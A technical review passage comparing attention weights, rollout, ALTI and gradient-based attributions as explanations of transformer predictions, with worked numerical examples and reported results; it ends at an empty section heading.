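Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, not the original words. They set the weights to zero one after another, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier's decision changed. They compared removing weights in order of size with removing them in random order, in order of the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and in order of the product of weight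 and gradient.

Attention usually beat the random order, but the gradient beat attention in the 16 models that mixed context before the attention layer. In 10 of those models, ranking by the gradient gave a smaller set than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient won on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. In the models that did not mix context, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

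The gradient had an advantage in this test because it is the slope with respect to the quantity that the test sets to zero, and its sign shows whether an item supports or opposes the decision. A sentence that counts against the decision can still have a large attention weight, and removing it makes the decision firmer. The test therefore shows that attention is poor at ranking hidden states by how much they support a decision, which is a narrower claim than that attention is uninformative. When Serrano and Smith removed a single item, the one with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than a random one did. But in their models with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision for roughly 84% to 90% of texts, even though most of these texts had about ten sentences or fewer.

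On transformers the result went the other way. One of the rankings Chrysostomou and Aletras tested used the last layer's attention from BERT's classification token, averaged over the heads. On film-review sentences, they had to remove 55% of the tokens in order of attention to change the prediction, at least eight points less than with gradient × input or integrated gradients, which had hardly beaten a random order. The gap was wider on news articles (43%, against 64% for gradient × input and 63% for integrated gradients) and on reports of medical trials (25%, against 42% for both). Attention beat integrated gradients on all five datasets, and it beat gradient × input on four and tied on the fifth. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which had helped in the recurrent models, made the ranking worse on three datasets and better on only one. Gradients also produced most of the worse-than-random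 results in Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test. These tests have all the problems of removing words, but those problems affect both attention and gradients, so a gap of 20 points is hard to dismiss.

### From one list of weights to 144 heads

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that the whole dispute had overlooked gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and ablation as obvious alternatives to attention. The goal in most of the papers was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. These methods were designed for that purpose, and they account for the whole computation from the embeddings to the output. Researchers were already judging attention by comparing it with gradients, so they could have used the gradients themselves, which take one line of code and one backward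 pass to compute.

Bastings and Filippova argue convincingly about which method addresses the question, but their argument can't establish which gives the better answer. A gradient accounts for the whole computation, but only for tiny changes to the input, and the results on BERT show that a method can address the right question and still rank the tokens badly. They don't endorse any particular method, and they acknowledge that some have proved unreliable.

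Bastings and Filippova also point out that the debate mostly concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, so its results are weak evidence about transformers. In those classifiers, the recurrent part has already spread information between the words, and attention is a final averaging step that makes little difference on some tasks. In a transformer, attention is the only way for information to move between positions. They cite work on translation, where making the attention weights equal badly damages the output.

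The reasons for the disagreement do apply to transformers. Hidden states mix context at every layer, and attention weights still have no sign and no link to a chosen output. Having many heads adds a new difficulty. BERT-base has 144, each with its own weights for every pair of positions, so anyone who wants one score per token has to pick a layer, a head and a position, or average over them.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a certain word, comparing cases in which the model obeyed with cases in which it used the word anyway. When the model was choosing its word, "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention in both cases, averaged over heads and layers. The mention of the forbidden word received 1.1% in the failures and 1.2% in the successes. These averages are too similar to distinguish the successes from the failures, though individual heads may still have differed.

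### Many attention patterns, one output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that, for transformers, alternatives must exist once a text is long enough. A head's output is $AT$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and the rows of $T$ are the head's transformed vectors $f(x_j)$, one per token.

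Each head in BERT-base reduces each hidden state to a vector of 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows of $T$ can be linearly independent. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some rows are linear combinations of others, and there are non-zero row vectors $\tilde a$ with $\tilde a T = 0$. Adding such a vector to a row of attention weights changes neither the head's output nor anything the model computes afterwards.

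The new weights must also be valid attention weights, so they must sum to one and none can be negative. To keep the sum at one, the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero. This removes one dimension, leaving at least $n - 64 - 1$ independent directions for a text of $n$ tokens, or at least 63 for a text of 128. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

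Different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The output is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 2$. Adding 0.2 times $(1, -2, 1)$ to the weights changes them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the middle token goes from the largest weight to the smallest. The weights still sum to 1 because $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$, and the output is still 2 because $1 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 0$.

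Brunner and colleagues propose to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Their *effective attention* is

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}\, A$$

where $\text{LN}(T)$, the left null space of $T$, is the set of all row vectors that $T$ turns into zero. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, $(0.14, 0.29, 0.43)$, which also gives an output of 2. These numbers do not add up to one, and in general some may be negative.

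Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT on Wikipedia passages. It was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, as the proof implies, but its correlation with raw attention fell steadily beyond that length.

What the proof means for explanations is less clear. The head's output does not determine the weights, but the model computes them and anyone can read them directly, so nobody needs to recover them from the output. The proof also does not show that the model could have produced the alternative weights for that text, an objection Wiegreffe and Pinter had already raised against the optimiser. Effective attention has a related weakness. It uses a consistent rule to choose one of the many patterns that would have had the same effect, and that pattern may differ from the one the head used. In the example, the head took 1.2 of its output of 2 from the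 middle token, but effective attention attributes most of the output to the third.

### Tracing attention back to the input

In the upper layers, an attention weight connects hidden states that have already mixed many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$ and allowing for the residual connection, which they count as half of every update:

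$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

*Attention rollout* then multiplies these matrices across all layers. The example below uses a two-token text and a two-layer model. Each row gives the shares that one position draws from each position.

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

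Suppose the model reads its answer from the first position. Two paths lead from there back to the first token. One stays at the first position and has a weight of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and the other passes through the second position and has a weight of $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.52. The same calculation for the second token gives $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.48$. Rollout therefore divides the credit almost equally between the two tokens, even though the last layer's raw attention gave 80% to the second position.

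*Attention flow* treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from the top to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For the first token this gives $\min(0.6, 0.8) + \min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.7$, and for the second $\min(0.6, 0.2) + \min(0.4, 0.9) = 0.6$. The scores don't add up to one because flow treats each token separately. Flow is also far slower than rollout, since its computing time can grow with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square.

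Abnar and Zuidema studied a six-layer encoder that reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. They computed rank correlations between its attention weights and gradients, and between its attention weights and scores from an ablation method that replaces one token at a time with an unknown-word token.

| Attention score | Correlation with ablation | Correlation with gradients |
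|---|---|---|
| Raw, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Raw, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow both agree with gradients much better than the last layer's raw attention does. But the first layer's raw attention does almost as well as rollout, since each position there still represents a single token. The agreement almost disappears on a more realistic model. For DistilBERT on film-review sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, on a sample of only 100 sentences.

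Rollout multiplies attention weights, so it shares most of their omissions. It ignores the feed-forward blocks and the lengths of the transformed vectors, and it fixes the residual connection's share at one half in every layer. It also gives the same scores for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the original tests compared rollout with scores from the same BERT model and with no other method except raw attention. The paper's own method weights the attention maps by gradients and relevance scores, so each class gets a different map. Other successors, such as ALTI, keep the multiplication but replace the attention weights with measures that include the vectors.

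There is a mathematical link between gradients and rollout. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, prove a bound on how strongly a token's embedding $x_i$ can affect the hidden state $h_j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

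Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention along one step of a path, summed over the heads, with an extra term for the residual connection when the path stays at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Apart from that constant, the right-hand side is very close to rollout. If $C^L$ is modest, a token that gets little attention along every path cannot have a large gradient, but a token that gets plenty of attention can still have a gradient near zero. The proof also leaves out how an embedding changes the attention weights, so even the claim about tokens with little attention holds only approximately.

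### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive a great deal of attention and contribute almost nothing. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], the separator token at the end of each passage. Over 90% of the attention from the [SEP] positions stayed on the two [SEP] tokens, so they are very unlikely to be collecting a summary of the passage for other positions to read.

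To study why BERT attends so much to [SEP], Clark and colleagues computed how fast its error at predicting masked words would change with each attention weight. From layer 5, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so attending slightly more or less to [SEP] barely changes the error. They concluded that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and it mostly attends to [SEP] at words that are not nouns.

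A small gradient shows only that small changes have little effect, but two measures that don't use gradients also suggest that [SEP] contributes little. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more attention [SEP] receives, the shorter its transformed vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The high attention and short vector largely cancel, so the contribution stays small. The second measure, effective attention, doesn't show the peak at [SEP] that raw attention weights have in the middle layers.

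Researchers now call such a token an *attention sink*. In decoders it is usually the first token, often a special beginning-of-text marker. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to it. One head in Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker, whose transformed vector is the shortest of all. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, so the meaning of the text cannot cause them. A heat map of a decoder's raw attention will therefore highlight the first token of almost any prompt. Rollout makes this worse, because early tokens in a decoder are visible from more positions than later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that their methods would need a correction for this.

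The sink still serves a purpose in the model. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so attention to the sink leaves less for other tokens. When Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning marker from Gemma's input and changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions' hidden states than with the marker in place. They also cite work showing that a model with a limited attention window performs worse when the sink falls outside it. An ablation test could therefore rank the first token as highly important, even though the head collects almost no information from it.

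## What happens to attributions when information has been mixed across many layers?

In the upper layers of a transformer, the hidden state at a word's position contains information from many other words, because every attention block adds some. Because of this context mixing, it is a mistake to treat a hidden state as the word at its position. Brunner and colleagues list three common practices that do so: labelling upper-layer attention maps with words, adding up the attention a position receives over several layers, and training a classifier on a hidden state to find out what the model has encoded about the word at that position. In a film review, a high score for the hidden state at "eastwood" might reflect "superb", three words earlier.

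A gradient taken all the way back to the embeddings avoids this mistake because the backward pass follows every route from the output to each token, including routes through other positions. But the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. It also adds up a huge number of routes, whose effects can cancel or make the total noisy.

### How much of a token remains in its hidden state

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure the mixing itself. Their method, *hidden token attribution*, differentiates a hidden state instead of a logit. If $e_j^l$ is the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $l$, the share of token $i$ in it is

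$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

In BERT-base, the hidden state and the embedding each have 768 numbers, so the derivative is a 768 × 768 table of slopes, which the norm reduces to one number. Dividing each norm by the sum of all the norms gives shares that add up to one. The method needs no classifier, so the researchers could apply it to pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning.

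They ran it on 408 examples from a dataset of paraphrases, with an average of 58 tokens each.

| After layer | Median share of the token at the same position | Hidden states with a different top contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After a single layer, a token contributes less than a third of its own hidden state. Even at the top layer, though, it contributes about six times the 1.7% it would if all 58 tokens contributed equally. Nouns, verbs and adjectives contribute more to their own hidden states than prepositions and determiners do. Most of the context comes from nearby words, although distant words contribute more in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

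The state above [CLS], the special token that BERT's classifiers read, is an exception. It draws mainly on the tokens around the separator between the two sentences. Brunner and colleagues suggest this comes from one of BERT's pre-training tasks, in which the model uses [CLS] to decide whether the second sentence follows the first. Fine-tuning BERT to classify sentiment would probably change this pattern.

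### Outweighed but still recoverable

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether a token can still be identified from its hidden state. They trained a linear map to turn each hidden state back into the embedding at the same position, then chose the nearest embedding in the same text. From the last layer, this recovered the right token 93% of the time, compared with 1.7% for random guessing.

The map only has to pick the right token from about 58, rather than from the whole vocabulary, which makes the test easier. BERT's input embeddings also include the token's position, so the map might partly recover the position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, so position is unlikely to explain the whole result.

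One experiment measures how much a token contributes to a hidden state, and the other measures whether the token can be recovered from it. A token can therefore contribute only a tenth of a hidden state and still be recoverable nearly every time. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The token at that position sets the first to 1 or −1, and the context sets the second to 9 or −9. The context outweighs the token nine to one, but a linear map that uses only the first number recovers the token every time. A hidden state with 768 numbers has plenty of room for a small, distinct trace of the original token.

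Something like this must happen often in BERT. In the last layer, another token contributes most to 30% of the hidden states, but the map fails on only 7%. So for at least 23% of the hidden states, the map recovers the original token even though another token contributes more. Brunner and colleagues did not work out how BERT stores the trace of the original token, though they suspect that most of it lies in the hidden state's direction rather than its length.

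In decoders, even more of the input can be recovered from hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all possible weights, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Given all the hidden states at one layer, their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the state matches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem and identifies efficient search as the remaining difficulty.

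These results can't be used to rank tokens by importance, because every token in the prompt is recoverable, including those that hardly matter. Changing "the" to "a" may shift the last hidden state only slightly and not change the prediction, but the proof requires only that the hidden states differ. Decoding "eastwood" from a classifier's last layer therefore doesn't show whether the classifier uses it.

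### The residual connection limits mixing

Hidden token attribution, Brunner and colleagues' method, is a gradient norm, so it measures how sensitive a hidden state is to each token, not how much each token contributed to it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*.

They measure mixing with the vectors themselves, extending their earlier work on attention to the whole attention block. Once the attention weights and the standard deviation used by LayerNorm are known, the block's output at a position is exactly a sum of one transformed vector per token, plus a constant. The researchers add up the vectors from all other positions and compare the length of that sum with the length of the vector from the position itself:

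$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{context} \rVert}{\lVert \text{context} \rVert + \lVert \text{own} \rVert}$$

They computed this ratio for BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages, and compared it with cruder measures.

| What the measure includes | Average share of context per block |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection counted as half | 48.6% |
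| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with LayerNorm | 18.8% |

Attention rollout assumes the value in the third row, which greatly overstates the mixing. The residual connection carries a much longer vector than the attention heads produce, and LayerNorm's learned scaling further increases the residual connection's relative contribution. The share of mixing varies widely, from 1.3% to 61.3%. It is higher for mask tokens in the middle and upper layers, where BERT has to predict the missing word from context. It also tends to be lower in larger models, at 15% in BERT-large compared with 37% in a tiny version.

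Kobayashi and colleagues' average of 18.8% is hard to reconcile with Brunner and colleagues' finding that other tokens already contribute about 70% of a hidden state after one layer. The feed-forward block, which only Brunner and colleagues include, may explain part of the gap. The two measures also combine the context differently, since Brunner and colleagues compute a norm for each token and add the norms, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the context vectors and take the norm of the sum.

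The measured share of context in a hidden state can depend heavily on whether the other tokens' vectors are summed before their lengths are taken. Suppose a token's own vector has length 30, and the other 57 tokens contribute vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The sum of the 57 vectors has length $\sqrt{57} \approx 7.5$, so Kobayashi and colleagues' ratio is $7.5/37.5$, or 20%. Adding the lengths separately gives $57/87$, or 66%. The first ratio is better for judging how far the context moved the state as a whole, and the second for judging the total size of the separate influences.

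The residual connection also slows mixing but doesn't stop it. If a hidden state keeps 81.2% of its own content at each block and none of the lost content returns, it has $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, left after 12 blocks. This calculation is crude, because vector lengths don't multiply like shares, but the result is close to Brunner and colleagues' 10.7%. So the small amount of mixing in one block doesn't justify treating a top-layer hidden state as a representation of the word at its position.

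### What happens when a gradient adds up every path

By the chain rule, the gradient for a token is a sum over all paths from its embedding to the output, where each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it. The backward pass computes this sum without listing the paths. In a 12-layer encoder with 58 tokens, a path from one token to the final [CLS] state can pass through any of the 58 positions after each of the first 11 layers. This gives $58^{11}$ sequences of positions, or about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, before counting the separate attention heads.

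The gradient's sum over paths is exact for tiny changes. When people use it to estimate the effect of removing or replacing something, small errors on individual paths can cause a large relative error in the total if the paths oppose each other. Suppose a component raises a logit by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Such near-cancellation is realistic because later layers sometimes compensate for changes in earlier ones, which is called self-repair.

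Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found this failure in decoders in *AtP*. They studied *attribution patching*, which estimates how the output would change if one internal component took the value it has on a different text. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the change in the component's value, so it resembles gradient × input but uses the value from the other text as the baseline instead of zero. Computing the exact change in output requires a separate run of the model for each component.

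Some components that mattered got scores near zero. In two of the three worst cases the researchers highlight among the feed-forward neurons, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, so the indirect effect must have cancelled most of it. The researchers address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputing the estimate, and averaging the absolute values. Blocking a layer removes some of the opposing paths, so an important component is less likely to score zero every time. This method requires one backward pass per layer, and taking absolute values discards the sign of the effect.

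Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects. This average was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

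In Zhang and Wang's tests of internal components, most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, and hardly any from the component's own non-linearity. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is a concern for input attribution because an embedding has the entire network above it. However, Zhang and Wang didn't test input tokens, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for them.

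They correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $M$ is the output, $\delta$ is the change in the component's value, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. One extra backward pass gives the second term without computing the whole matrix. On a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, the correction reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3.0%. Integrated gradients with ten steps did about as well, at 3.3%.

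On the same task with a different model, Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5% because the change was too large for a second-order approximation. Five corrected steps reduced it to 18.0%. On factual questions, the error for the same model stayed at about 64% with either five corrected steps or ten steps of integrated gradients. This is puzzling because the integral for a single component should converge on its exact effect. Either the output changes very sharply somewhere along the path, or something other than curvature is causing the error.

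### ALTI follows shares instead of slopes

ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in their work on context mixing, does not use gradients. It computes the share that each position contributes to every other position within a layer, then chains these shares through all the layers.

The first step is Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition, which writes the output $y_i$ of an attention block as a sum of transformed vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each position $j$, plus a constant. Kobayashi and colleagues would score each vector by its length. Ferrando and colleagues object that length ignores direction, and that a few dimensions with unusually large values dominate it. They score a vector by how close it comes to the output, using the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values:

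$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

Suppose three positions contribute the vectors (5, 1), (−3, 0) and (2, 1), which add up to an output of (4, 2). The output's L1 norm is 6. The three vectors lie at L1 distances of 2, 9 and 3 from the output, so the numerators are 4, 0 and 3, and the shares are 57%, 0% and 43%. Shares based on ordinary (L2) length would be 49%, 29% and 22%, ranking the second position above the third. ALTI gives the second position nothing because its vector points away from the output. This choice is debatable because removing that vector would change the output considerably.

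The second step collects the shares into one matrix $C$ per layer and multiplies the matrices, as attention rollout does with attention weights:

$$R = C^{L} \cdot C^{L-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

For a classifier, the row of $R$ for [CLS] gives the final scores of the input tokens.

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with other methods on short film-review sentences, long film reviews, Yelp reviews of businesses, and a task in which the model predicts whether a hidden verb is singular or plural. These are the comprehensiveness figures for BERT, where higher is better:

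| Method | Film sentences | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.083 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients (L2) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

ALTI scores highest everywhere, and on Yelp its score is more than twice that of integrated gradients. Another table in the same paper gives ALTI 0.221 instead of 0.255 in what appears to be the same setting, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is still twice that of integrated gradients, so the ranking holds, but the exact margin is uncertain. On sufficiency, however, ALTI and one version of integrated gradients tied on Yelp at 0.022.

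ALTI's margin over the best gradient method also depends on the model. On Yelp, ALTI scored 0.237 against 0.128 with DistilBERT, but 0.138 against 0.102 with RoBERTa.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that gradient methods become less accurate on longer texts. The Yelp results fit this, as does Atanasova and colleagues' finding that the gradient norm did no better than random on long film reviews. But in Ferrando and colleagues' results, ALTI's lead over integrated gradients is 0.094 on both the short film sentences and the long film reviews. If length were the main cause, the lead should be larger on the long reviews. Something else about the Yelp reviews or the classifier trained on them probably matters too.

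Most of ALTI's advantage comes from how it measures contributions within a layer. When the researchers scored vectors by length but still multiplied the matrices, comprehensiveness on the film sentences was 0.134, compared with 0.300 for the distance-based score using the same L2 norm. Multiplying matrices across layers therefore traces mixing correctly only if the contributions in each matrix are accurate.

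In another experiment, Ferrando and colleagues fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their random initialisation before pre-training. For every pair of models, they compared the top-scoring quarter of the tokens and the full rankings. ALTI's results agreed more across models than those of the gradient methods, which they interpret as greater robustness. They base the test on implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with identical outputs should get identical scores.

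However, the ten models do not give identical outputs for every input. Two of them may classify a review as negative because of different words, in which case faithful attributions should differ. A method that ignored the model and always highlighted the same words would get a perfect score on this test. The result suggests that gradients are noisier, but the evidence that ALTI is faithful has to come from the removal tests, which have their own problems with unnatural text.

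ALTI also can't show why the model predicted one class rather than another. It measures how much each token contributes to the final [CLS] state but leaves out the classifier applied to that state, so its scores, like attention weights, are the same for every class. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks and treats the attention weights as fixed, so a token that mainly redirects attention to other tokens gets little credit for doing so. A gradient includes all of these effects, though only to first order.

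### Splitting the attribution by layer

Two methods from 2026 apply integrated gradients to parts of the model instead of the whole. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) attributes the output of one layer to its input, with separate scores for attention and for the rest of the layer. For each position, it measures how far the layer's output vector moves from its value on a baseline input, and uses integrated gradients to divide that distance among the input positions. It then multiplies the scores for the two parts and checks whether the result matches integrated gradients applied to the whole layer.

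The match depends heavily on the baseline. On 1,700 sentences with BERT-base, the average distance between the two lists of shares was 0.214 when every position started from the hidden state of the position being explained, and 0.777 when every position started from zero. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because changing the baseline also changes the reference scores.

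Another reason not to prefer the lower figure is that it leaves out how much of a token stays at its own position, which is central to any account of mixing. That score is missing because a position that serves as its own baseline always scores zero. When the researchers filled in an estimate of the missing score in both lists, the distance was 0.784.

LIG computes scores only within a layer and does not connect them to a final prediction. Suzuki and colleagues did not test the scores by removing tokens. They describe a shift from local relations in the early layers to sentence-wide relations in the late layers, but they base this on inspecting a single sentence.

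Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks at which layer a decoder's prediction takes shape. The method takes the hidden states at one position and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to each, as if the model had stopped there. This gives a probability $p_L$ for the chosen token at each layer $L$. Integrating the gradient of that probability from one layer's hidden state to the next gives exactly the difference between the two probabilities:

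$$\text{score of layer } L = p_L - p_{L-1}$$

The scores therefore add up to the total change in probability. They also need no gradients, and the default version of IG-Lens subtracts one probability from the next.

Nguyen tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For "capital", layer 12 got a score of 0.96. For "anoi", the second piece of "Hanoi", the last layer got the largest score, 0.59. But layer 12 was the lowest layer in this analysis, so its score covers everything up to that point, and the probability of "capital" may have risen much earlier.

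IG-Lens divides the prediction among layers rather than input tokens, so it can't show whether "Vietnam" or "capital" led to "Hanoi". It also leaves out the effect a hidden state has through later attention and feed-forward blocks. If an early layer retrieves the city's name at the position of "Vietnam", and attention moves it to the final position only at layer 15, IG-Lens credits layer 15. Nguyen proposes removing or replacing layers to see whether the high-scoring ones matter most, but has not yet run that test.

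## Why do normalisation and attention layers distort gradient attributions, and can this be repaired?

A transformer computes its attention weights and normalisation factors from the input, so changing one token's embedding changes them too. The gradient includes these effects, which is correct for tiny changes. But they can cancel most of a token's gradient × input score or inflate it, so the scores can be unreliable as a division of the output among the tokens.

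In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers responsible by testing each one for *conservation*, which is completeness applied to each layer separately. A layer conserves the score if the total gradient × input is the same for the vectors that enter it as for the vectors that leave it. Matrix multiplication conserves the score, but LayerNorm and attention heads do not.

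### LayerNorm cancels the scores

Doubling every entry of a vector also doubles the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. Gradient × input, summed over a vector's entries, is the rate at which the model's output changes as the vector is scaled. If scaling has no effect on that output, the sum is zero, however much the output depends on the vector.

In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If $c_k$ is entry $k$ minus the mean, scaling the vector by $s$ gives

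$$y_k(s) = \frac{s\,c_k}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + s^2\,\mathrm{Var}}}$$

The slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $y_k$ times $1 - \mathrm{Var}/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var})$. Multiplying by the gradient for $y_k$ and adding up the entries gives Ali and colleagues' result:

$$\sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}}\right) \sum_k y_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_k}$$

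If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-12}$ and the variance is 0.0025, the factor is $4 \times 10^{-10}$, so almost all of the total is lost in the step back through LayerNorm. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse.

In a simplified example, a hidden state is (3, 4), where the first number comes from one token and the second from another. The model divides the vector by its length, 5, and outputs ten times the first number of the result, which is 6. The output's gradients with respect to the two original numbers are 1.28 and −0.96, so the gradient × input scores are 3.84 and −3.84. The negative score is correct, because raising the second number lengthens the vector and so shrinks the first number after the division. But the two scores add up to zero, so they can't account for an output of 6.

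### Which layer counts as the embedding?

The formula has two consequences for BERT. Both are derivations, not experimental results.

BERT adds word, position and segment vectors at each position and applies LayerNorm to the sum before the first attention block. Each position is normalised separately, and the sum affects the output only through LayerNorm. The dot product of the summed embedding and its gradient is therefore close to zero for every token. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so what remains after the cancellation is mostly rounding error. Heat maps usually scale their colours to the largest score, so the result may still look normal.

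Multiplying the gradient by the word vector alone avoids the near-zero score but doesn't fix the problem. BERT adds the word, position and segment vectors together, so all three have the same gradient, and their scores sum to almost zero. If the word scores 0.8, its position and segment must together score about −0.8. Computing gradient × input after the LayerNorm gives the same token a third score, which this particular collapse doesn't affect. Two people can therefore compute gradient × input "at the embeddings" of the same BERT model and get different rankings. The gradient norm doesn't collapse, because it isn't multiplied by the embedding, but it also depends on the layer where it is measured. Before the LayerNorm, a position whose summed vector has half the spread gets about twice the gradient, other things being equal.

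Llama normalises a copy of the hidden state for each block, while the original continues along the residual connection, so the scores at its embeddings need not vanish. Scores still collapse at the top of the stack, because Llama normalises the last hidden state before computing the logits.

The other consequence concerns integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Suppose the path scales BERT's summed embeddings from 0 to their real values, with the same $\varepsilon$ and variance as before. At a fraction $t$ of the way along, LayerNorm's output has reached this share of its final length:

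$$\frac{t\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + t^2\,\mathrm{Var}}}$$

The share is 71% at $t = 0.00002$ and 99.5% at $t = 0.0002$. From there to $t = 1$, the rest of the model receives practically the same input. With 100 evenly spaced steps, the first sample is at $t = 0.01$, long after the change is over. With 1,000 steps it is at $t = 0.001$, which is still too late. A sample as low as $t = 0.00002$ requires at least 50,000 steps. At the points sampled with 100 or 1,000 steps, the dot products are close to zero, so the scores sum to almost zero instead of the difference between the two outputs.

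The completeness check reveals this error immediately. A baseline of mask tokens largely avoids it, since the path then runs between two vectors of ordinary length. The error may explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline only matched gradient × input on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' planted-token test. That explanation holds only if the software scaled the summed embeddings.

### Attention counts some effects twice

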